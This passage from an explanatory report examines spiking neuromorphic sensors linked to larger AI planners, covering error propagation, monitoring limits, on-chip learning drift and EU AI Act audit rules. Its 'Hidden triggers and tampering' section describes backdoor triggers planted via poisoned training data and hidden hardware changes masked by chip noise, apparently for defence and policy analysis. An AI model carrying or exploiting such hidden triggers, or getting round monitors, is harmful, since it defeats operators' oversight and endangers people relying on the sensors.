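The middle module computes γ, β and g from the sensor readings. Suppose the number stands for forward speed and the planner has set it to 0.8. In free movement, with γ = 0, g = 1 and β = 0, the arm moves forward at 0.8. If the arm hits something, γ can fall to −1, which cancels the plan, and a β of −0.3 makes the arm pull back. (The values are invented, and the real numbers have no such simple meanings.)

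The withdrawal reflex bypasses the planner and takes less than 50 milliseconds, while each pass of the planner takes more than 200. In a collision test, the robot recovered in 54.8 percent of trials. The conventional systems that Guo and colleagues compared it with never recovered and often kept pushing along the blocked path.

| | Two-camera device | NeuroVLA robot |
|---|---|---|
| What passes between the parts | A wake-up signal | Intention tokens, adjusted using force readings |
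| How often | Only when something moves | Planner: under 5 times a second; force readings: about 200 times a second |
| Which part acts | The larger network, by sending a report | The spiking controller, by moving the arms |

Guo and colleagues ran the spiking controller on an FPGA, where each inference took 2.19 milliseconds and 0.87 millijoules. That is about 0.4 watts, four times the upper limit for a milliwatt system, excluding the GPU that runs the other two parts. The robot as a whole uses far more power than a milliwatt system, but its small controller controls two moving arms.

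A monitor also has to be able to read what passes between the parts. The two-camera device sends labels such as "person" by radio, which anyone can understand. The robot's intention tokens are learned numbers, so an inspector reading a log of them would not find the planner's intention stated in words. *Spike-driven Vision-Language-Action Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single spiking system trained on vision, instructions and movement together, so no plain-language message passes between the camera and the arm.

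### One false report, step by step

An error can pass through a chain even when every later step is correct. In an invented example, an airport installs spiking cameras that distinguish drones from birds, like the surveillance camera Navy STP describes. A language model receives the cameras' reports and is allowed to stop take-offs.

1. A gull glides past the north fence without flapping. The camera's network labels it a drone and sends "drone, north fence, confidence 93 percent".
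2. The language model looks up the airport's rule, which says to stop take-offs if a drone comes within a kilometre of the runway. The north fence is 400 metres away.
3. The model concludes that the rule applies and sends the order.
4. The runway lights turn red, and the aircraft wait.

If a spiking sensor mistakes a gull for a drone, the language model's log will contain the sensor's report, a rule and a conclusion that follows from them, but nothing to show an inspector that the object was a gull. Such a mistake can do a lot of harm. In December 2018, drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for more than a day and disrupted about 1,000 flights, although police never found a drone.

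A larger model can catch some of these errors if it has more evidence. Suppose 1,000 birds pass the camera for every drone, and the small network recognises 95 percent of drones but mistakes 1 percent of birds for drones. It then sends about ten false reports for every true one, so only 9 percent of its reports are right, whatever confidence the message gives. If the language model waits until a second camera also reports a drone, and the cameras make their mistakes independently, 90 percent of the confirmed reports are right. But two cameras with the same weights will probably both mistake the same gull for a drone, so the second would help much less.

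Nobody seems to have published an experiment that follows a spiking sensor's error through a language-model planner to a physical action, but conventional systems have shown how a perception error can lead to a harmful action. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car until it was too late to stop. The car's safety driver was looking at a phone.

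An accurate report can also be out of date when it arrives, because the scene changes while the network computes. *Bend the Clock* (2026) examines this delay in event-camera detectors. If a detector needs a tenth of a second, a car at 50 kilometres per hour is 1.4 metres further on by the time the robot receives its position. On recordings of fast-flying birds and insects, the best ordinary detector scored 2.25 points out of 100 when the test compared its output with where the animals were when the output arrived, while a detector that predicted ahead scored 20.95. A developer who tests only against the scene as the camera recorded it will overestimate the accuracy of the output the planner receives.

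Errors can also arise when the sensor's data are converted for the larger model. *How Far Can Frozen Vision-Language Models Go on Event Data?* (2026) explains that ordinary vision-language models cannot read an event camera's raw stream, so a developer first has to turn the events into a picture. The larger model has no access to whatever that picture leaves out, however well it reasons.

### Hidden triggers and tampering

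An attacker may also corrupt a sensor on purpose. One method is a backdoor, which makes a trained network give a label the attacker chose when a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. The network behaves almost normally on all other input. *Sneaky Spikes* (2023) reports success rates of around 100 percent in spiking networks after attackers tampered with 10 percent of the training data. *T-Backdoor* (Miah, Vu and Bi, 2026) also reports nearly 100 percent on three public datasets, with triggers that withstood the existing defences tested.

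These results come from benchmark recordings, so the rates might be lower for a camera outdoors. They still weaken the argument that thorough testing can replace monitoring, because a network with a hidden trigger passes ordinary tests unless the testers happen to try the right pattern. If the attacker corrupted the training data, comparing the weights in the field with the developer's copy would not help either, because that copy contains the same trigger.

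BrainChip's advertising claim that "No cloud connection means no attack surface" may hold for attacks over the internet, but it doesn't hold for a trigger that was in the neural network before the device left the factory.

Attackers can also target the hardware. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies of circuits secretly altered during design or manufacture. In one study, a hidden change to a spiking accelerator added only 0.028 percent to its power use, much less than the variation a moving branch would cause in the Swedish drone detector. In another, small manufacturing changes made a network misread particular handwritten digits and left the others mostly unaffected. Sorrentino and colleagues warn that the natural noise and drift of some neuromorphic components can mask such tampering.

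They also consider the evidence immature. Most of the work on hidden circuits and deliberately induced faults relies on simulation, and few researchers have demonstrated either on a finished neuromorphic chip. The studies show that these attacks are possible in principle but provide little evidence of how often anyone would attempt one.

*On the Trustworthiness of Spiking Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Systems* (Spyrou, Stratigopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports a result more favourable to spiking networks. The researchers made tiny changes to pictures to fool a spiking network and a conventional one with a comparable layout. The spiking network stayed more accurate on three sets of small pictures. However, the attacks follow the network's gradients, which are only approximate for a spiking network, so weaker attacks may explain part of the advantage.

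### Faults that nobody caused on purpose

Ageing, radiation and manufacturing defects can change a chip without any attacker. Spyrou and colleagues review experiments in which researchers deliberately introduced such faults. Dead neurons, which never fire, usually did limited damage, but saturated neurons, which fire all the time, could ruin the network's accuracy. Faults in the output layer always did the most damage.

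In the Swedish detector, a saturated "drone" output neuron would cause constant alarms, and the operator would soon replace the unit, whereas a saturated "no drone" neuron would stop the unit from raising any alarms.

A fault in memory can also flip a single bit of a weight. If an 8-bit weight has the value 5, flipping its lowest bit changes it to 4, which hardly matters, but flipping its highest bit changes it to −123. An error in the memory that routes spikes can be just as serious, because it can connect the wrong neurons.

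Chips can check themselves for many of these faults. Spyrou and colleagues describe a design in which a small counter tracks a neuron's output spikes and resets whenever an input spike arrives. If the neuron keeps firing without input, the counter overflows and the chip can disable the neuron. Developers can also store a short set of test inputs on the chip and replay them when it is idle. The result would fit in a daily status message. However, a self-test would probably miss a hidden trigger, because the test inputs do not include it.

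Without such messages, a failed sensor is hard to investigate. Suppose a camera misses an intruder in March and a technician collects it in June. Unless the device recorded its input, nobody can replay what it saw. If a flipped bit caused the failure, the error may have disappeared when the device restarted and loaded fresh weights. On a chip that learns, the network itself may also have changed since March. *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics* (2026) notes that Akida can update its weights locally without sending data to a host processor. A regular checksum of the weights, a short number that changes when they do, would at least show when they changed.

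### Is it enough to watch the larger part?

The defender's reply is strongest when the larger model runs in a data centre. Every report arrives over a link, so the operator can log it, compare it with reports from other sensors and hold back an action until a person has approved it. The operator can also see common-cause failures across the fleet, such as a sudden rise in false "drone" reports when gulls start migrating.

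Monitoring the data centre is enough to stop many wrong actions, but it does not reveal what the sensors missed, because a missed object produces no report. To find missed objects, the operator also needs occasional pictures from the sensors, taken at random times, including times when nothing woke the device. An uncompressed picture from the two-camera device is 76,800 bytes, or about 1,700 LoRaWAN messages of 45 bytes. At the lowest energy per message measured for the boards discussed earlier, sending it would take about 60 joules, nearly as much as the device uses in a day. Sending one picture a week would shorten the device's three-month battery life by about nine days, though compression would make that loss much smaller.

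The reply is much weaker when the larger model runs on the same vehicle as the sensor. A vehicle's battery can power a large model, and nobody outside the vehicle may be able to observe it. The operator can install monitoring software on board, but it will not help much if it monitors only the planner. In the NeuroVLA robot, dozens of force readings can arrive between two planner outputs, and the arm may pull back before the second one. The software has to record the motor commands and the sensor readings that led to them. Twenty 4-byte numbers recorded 200 times a second come to 58 megabytes an hour, which fits easily on a memory card. That record helps an investigator afterwards, but preventing harm during the trip still requires a local guard with its own sensors.

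When alarms go only to people, those people can be a good check on false reports, provided they have another way to find out what happened. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because ground radars had not confirmed the launch and he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

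Like a data centre, people who wait for a sensor's alarms may not learn about events the sensor misses. *Privacy-preserving fall detection at the edge using Sony IMX636 event-based vision sensor* (Khacef, Weidel and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for falls among elderly people that uses an event camera and a Loihi 2 chip. Strict privacy requirements mean that the analysis has to run at the sensor. A carer can identify a false alarm by entering the room, but nobody is alerted to a missed fall, and there may be no recording to review later. The care home therefore needs regular visits or an emergency button that works separately from the camera, in addition to the alarms.

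Even if people read a sensor's alarms at first, the owner of the receiving computer can later, without changing the sensor, send the alarms to a language model that is allowed to unlock doors or call an ambulance. The manufacturer may have judged the sensor safe to leave unmonitored because a person would read every alarm, and may never learn that this has changed.

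## Audit rules for chips that keep learning after deployment

A sensor can change its behaviour without anyone connecting it to something new, if its chip goes on learning. Kashif and colleagues, who earlier warned about devices that learn without an audit trail, make a broader claim in the same paper. They argue that governments designed their AI rules for fixed networks trained in data centres, and that neuromorphic systems slip through three gaps:

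1. **Compute thresholds.** Some rules treat the number of operations used to train a model as a sign of its capability and risk. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 US order had one of 10²⁶. A spiking chip computes only when spikes arrive, so Kashif and colleagues consider such thresholds inapplicable to it.
2. **Inspectable weights.** Auditors assume that a network's weights stay as the developer documented them. If the chip changes them, a certificate describes a network that no longer exists.
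3. **Data records.** Rules on training data assume that training ends before deployment. A chip that learns in the field trains on whatever its sensor picks up, including people who never agreed to it.

An auditor can test a system's outputs, examine its weights and activity, or review the developer's records. Kashif and colleagues write that neuromorphic systems resist all of these methods, because millions of weights keep changing and a microscopic difference can alter the whole network's behaviour. That is a fair worry about chips that learn, but many neuromorphic chips don't. The Swedish drone detector runs on Speck, which can't learn, so an auditor could use all of these methods on the detector.

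### How a chip changes its own weights

Many learning rules for spiking chips adjust each connection using only the spikes at its two ends. The best known is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which neuroscientists observed in living neurons in the 1990s. If an input spike arrives shortly before the neuron fires, it may have helped to cause the firing, so the rule strengthens that connection. An input spike that arrives shortly afterwards came too late to help, so the rule weakens the connection. With some typical constants, the change in weight is

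+0.010 × e^(−Δt/20) if the input comes before the neuron fires

−0.012 × e^(−Δt/20) if the input comes after

where Δt is the gap in milliseconds. At a gap of 5 milliseconds, the connection gains 0.0078 or loses 0.0093. At 60 milliseconds, either change is below 0.001.

Imagine a neuron with a threshold of 1 in one of the heating-pump sensors described earlier. One input carries the knock of a worn bearing and has a weight of 1.2, the highest the designer allows. Another carries the rattle of a loose cover and has a weight of 0.3. The neuron fires for the knock and ignores the rattle, so the sensor passes its test. Later a bearing wears out under a loose cover, and every knock comes 5 milliseconds after a rattle:

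| Rattle-and-knock pairs so far | Weight of the knock | Weight of the rattle | What makes the neuron fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.30 | The knock |
| 50 | 1.20 | 0.69 | The knock |
| 90 | 1.20 | 1.00 | Either one alone |
| 112 | 0.99 | 1.20 | The rattle only |

After 90 pairs, the rattle alone makes the neuron fire. The neuron then cannot fire again for a few milliseconds, so the knock arrives too late and loses weight each time. After another 22 pairs, a knock without a rattle no longer makes the neuron fire. If a technician replaces the bearing but leaves the cover loose, the lamp will keep lighting up even though the bearing is new. If the technician also tightens the cover, the sensor will miss the next worn bearing.

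The hardware works correctly throughout, so a check for faulty circuits would find nothing. In practice, designers change the weights in smaller steps and add rules that keep them in balance, which makes such a shift slower and less likely. But a test at deployment covers only the weights the chip had that day. A year later, two units that passed the same test may respond differently to the same pump.

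Researchers can choose other learning rules too. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) describes Intel's Loihi as the first chip of its kind to have a programmable learning engine in every core.

### What chips have learned so far

The measured cases are mostly successes. *CLANE* (2026) describes a system that recognises human actions through an event camera. The researchers first trained its network on 38 actions, then had it learn 12 more from ten examples each. The version of the learning method designed for Loihi reached a final accuracy of 73 percent. On Loihi 2, the learning part used 95 times less energy than on an Nvidia Jetson computer and ran 10 times as fast, with a 2.6 percent loss in accuracy.

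*Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. With the same method, each learning step on Loihi 2 was about four times as fast as on a Jetson's graphics processor and used 183 times less energy. But the most accurate method on the graphics processor scored 6.2 percentage points higher.

A chip can also learn to control something by trial and error. In *All On-Board* (2026), Loihi 2 learned to balance a pole on a moving cart that was simulated on the same chip. The paper reports over 1,000 times better energy efficiency than an ordinary processor, partly because Loihi 2 drew 600 times less power. That comparison apparently leaves out the chip's built-in conventional cores, which drew 1.56 watts, since including them would mean the ordinary processor drew more than 900 watts.

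These experiments suggest that energy limits will soon stop preventing small devices from learning. They also support the concern about data records. A common way to stop a network from forgetting old tasks is to store earlier examples and train on them again. In the *CLANE* experiments, this took 850 megabytes of external memory, and fetching the examples would have cancelled the energy savings. The method used on Loihi 2 stores no past samples, so nobody can later look up which recordings caused the chip to learn a mistake.

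Nobody seems to have published a measured case of harmful drift on a neuromorphic chip in the field. That is weak evidence of safety, because few such chips learn in the field and mistakes on an unmonitored chip would go unrecorded. The best-known example of harmful learning after release is Tay, an ordinary chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Users taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Microsoft could act that fast because the messages were public and the chatbot ran on Microsoft's servers.

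On-chip learning still seems uncommon in products. Most neuromorphic processors run networks trained elsewhere, and Loihi 2 is a research chip. BrainChip sells its Akida chips and advertises on-chip learning, but there appears to be no public count of customer devices that use it. In first-generation Akida chips, only the network's final layer can learn, which limits how far the device's behavior can drift.

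### Energy per inference

Kashif and colleagues propose two measures to replace counts of operations and copies of weights. One is energy per inference, the energy a chip needs to produce one output. Regulators would require every maker of chips for edge devices to publish this figure for a standard test. For example, Kashif and colleagues cite about 0.0025 millijoules for Loihi 2 to recognise a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules for graphics processors of similar accuracy.

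The energy-per-inference figure would help buyers, as long as everyone counts idle power the same way. For the Delft drone's chip, including idle power raised the energy per inference about 175-fold. The figure would also help a regulator work out what a device can run on its battery. If recognising a digit takes 0.0025 millijoules, a device can recognise 4,000 digits a second on 10 milliwatts.

Energy per inference is a poor measure of risk because it doesn't reflect a system's authority. A chip that recognises digits uses the same energy whether it sorts post or reads the dose on a prescription. Energy per inference also stays the same when the chip learns something wrong.

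### The weight-change ratio

The other measure is meant for learning itself. Kashif and colleagues write that many neuromorphic chips can set a one-bit flag whenever a learning rule changes a weight, though they name no chip that does this. The device would count the flags over a period and calculate

weight-change ratio = weights modified in the period ÷ all weights

A low, steady ratio suggests that the network has almost stopped changing. A sudden jump may mean that the network is adapting to new surroundings or that somebody has tampered with it. The device would log the ratio, and software could restrict a network whose ratio exceeds a limit.

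This has real advantages for a device with no link. The ratio takes up only a few bytes, it reveals nothing about the people the sensor has recorded, and a local guard could stop the learning without asking anyone. It is less clear that the ratio would identify the right moments to do so. Here are four invented weeks for a pump sensor with 100,000 weights:

| Week | Weights modified | Ratio | Effect |
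|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 200 | 0.2% | None |
| New pump installed | 15,000 | 15% | The sensor learns the new pump's hum and works better |
| Loose cover | 202 | 0.2% | The sensor stops responding to worn bearings |
| Hard frost, learning switched off | 0 | 0% | Thickened grease hides worn bearings |

A 5 percent limit would interrupt the useful learning and miss both failures. With the loose cover, the harm comes from two weights, which are hard to pick out among the 200 that change in any week. In the frost, the network has not changed at all, but the pumps no longer sound like its training data.

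The ratio counts how many weights changed, not how much they changed or what they do. A developer could add up the sizes of the changes instead, but a large change may be harmless and a small one may push a neuron across its threshold. The ratio may also miss tampering and memory errors that a checksum would reveal. No flag appears when an intruder writes new weights directly into the memory or when radiation flips a bit, because neither change goes through the learning rule.

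A self-test with stored recordings, like the one above, is more informative than counting changes. The sensor could run it every night with learning switched off, and restore an older copy of its weights if it misses a worn bearing in the recordings. The test would catch the effect of the loose cover but not of the frost, because the recordings predate it, so somebody still has to inspect a few pumps in winter.

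Examining the weights is also more practical than Kashif and colleagues suggest. Loihi and Akida are digital chips, so a technician could in principle copy their weights exactly over a cable. Sending 100,000 one-byte weights by radio would take about 2,200 of the 45-byte LoRaWAN messages discussed earlier, and the device could store a weekly copy for later collection. Inspection is much harder on chips that store each weight as an analogue quantity, such as the conductance of a tiny component, because repeated readings differ slightly. The paper accounts for this difference in another recommendation, which is to classify hardware by whether its weights are fixed, change through continued learning or change through analogue states, and to adapt the risk assessment accordingly.

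### Why the compute threshold hardly matters for small devices

The EU threshold applies to general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks. *Article 51*, which the European Commission has published online, presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and then classes it as a model with systemic risk. The Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models.

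No milliwatt system comes close to that number. If a chip used its full 10 milliwatts for learning, and every operation were an 8-bit addition at the 0.03 picojoules given earlier, it would need almost a million years to reach 10²⁵ operations. Small conventional networks are just as far below the threshold. A pump sensor is below it because the sensor is small, and would still be below it with an ordinary processor.

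The argument about compute could matter for a powerful general-purpose model trained on spiking hardware, but nobody seems to have built one. The largest spiking language models described earlier were trained on graphics processors, where developers can count the operations as usual.

Under Article 51, the Commission can also classify a model that doesn't meet the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, include the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the estimated energy used for training. The Commission can also change the threshold as hardware becomes more efficient.

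President Trump revoked the US order on 20 January 2025, about a year before Kashif and colleagues published their paper, which still lists it among binding laws. The list also includes a Canadian bill that lapsed the same month, when the parliamentary session ended.

### Duties that depend on the use

The parts of the AI Act that matter most for small devices apply to "high-risk" systems, which are classified by their purpose rather than by how much compute they use. According to the National Law Review, Annex III includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Running on a neuromorphic chip does not exempt a spiking network in a heart monitor from the high-risk requirements.

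Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and the records have to help identify risks and substantial modifications. A device can keep these records without a radio, though somebody would still have to collect them. If it stored 32 bytes a day, containing a checksum, the weight-change ratio and a self-test result, ten years of records would take up about 117 kilobytes.

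Human oversight is harder when a device has no network connection. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them during use and, where appropriate, interrupt them. A stop button on the case is enough if a worker is beside the machine, but not if the machine is operating alone in a forest.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which had been due in August 2026, and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives one reason for the change as the lack of readiness of technical standards and national authorities. For now, many small devices escape the high-risk duties, but so do large conventional systems with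 the same uses.

The Omnibus also changes the rules for machinery, which affects robots. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, most of the AI Act's high-risk regime will no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery regulation.

*Article 2* of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army could therefore use the Swedish drone detector without following the Act, and only the weapons rules discussed earlier would apply. The exemption would not cover a manufacturer's sale of the same unit to a power station.

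### The Act already expects systems to learn

The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so Kashif and colleagues are mistaken if they mean that the EU's lawmakers overlooked learning after deployment. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a camera might flag certain people more often and then learn from its own flags.

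The central rule, in the European Commission's *Article 43*, requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification. Changes the system learns do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment has to cover those changes.

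The phrase "determined in advance" is hard to interpret for STDP. The manufacturer of the pump sensor knows the learning rule exactly but cannot know which sounds will occur in a particular cellar. It could set limits in advance, such as letting only the final layer learn or requiring the sensor to recognise at least 19 of 20 stored recordings. Learning within those limits would plausibly count as determined in advance. A sensor that drifted beyond them might need a new assessment, but without a log or a link nobody would know that it had drifted.

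Responsibility may also shift. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, explains that someone who modifies a system in a way that makes it high-risk may become its new provider and take on a provider's duties. That works for a shop owner who deliberately teaches a camera to evaluate staff. But when a sensor learns a mistake from a loose cover, nobody has modified it on purpose, so the manufacturer is the obvious party to hold responsible. The Act's requirements leave room for dispute even when systems don't learn. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15.

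### What lawmakers assume about small systems

The Act's high-risk rules contain no exemption for small or low-power networks. The lawmakers assumed that most systems need no special monitoring, but they based this on a system's purpose, which is closer to authority than to capability. A spiking network that plays a sound when a toy moves has no logging duty, while a network of the same size that decides whether a gas valve stays open may have one.

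The Omnibus makes the manufacturer's description of that purpose more important. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, that status now depends on whether the provider intends the system to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for convenience, efficiency or performance do not qualify. A firm that sells its pump sensor as a maintenance aid would probably avoid the high-risk duties, even if a landlord later wires the lamp's signal to the pump's power supply. The landlord may then unknowingly have become the new provider.

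The classification also applies to each product separately. The Commission can consider how widely people use a kind of system when it extends the list of high-risk uses, but a particular product does not become high-risk because a million people buy it. The German solar inverters would have looked harmless under such a test, since each one controlled only a few panels.
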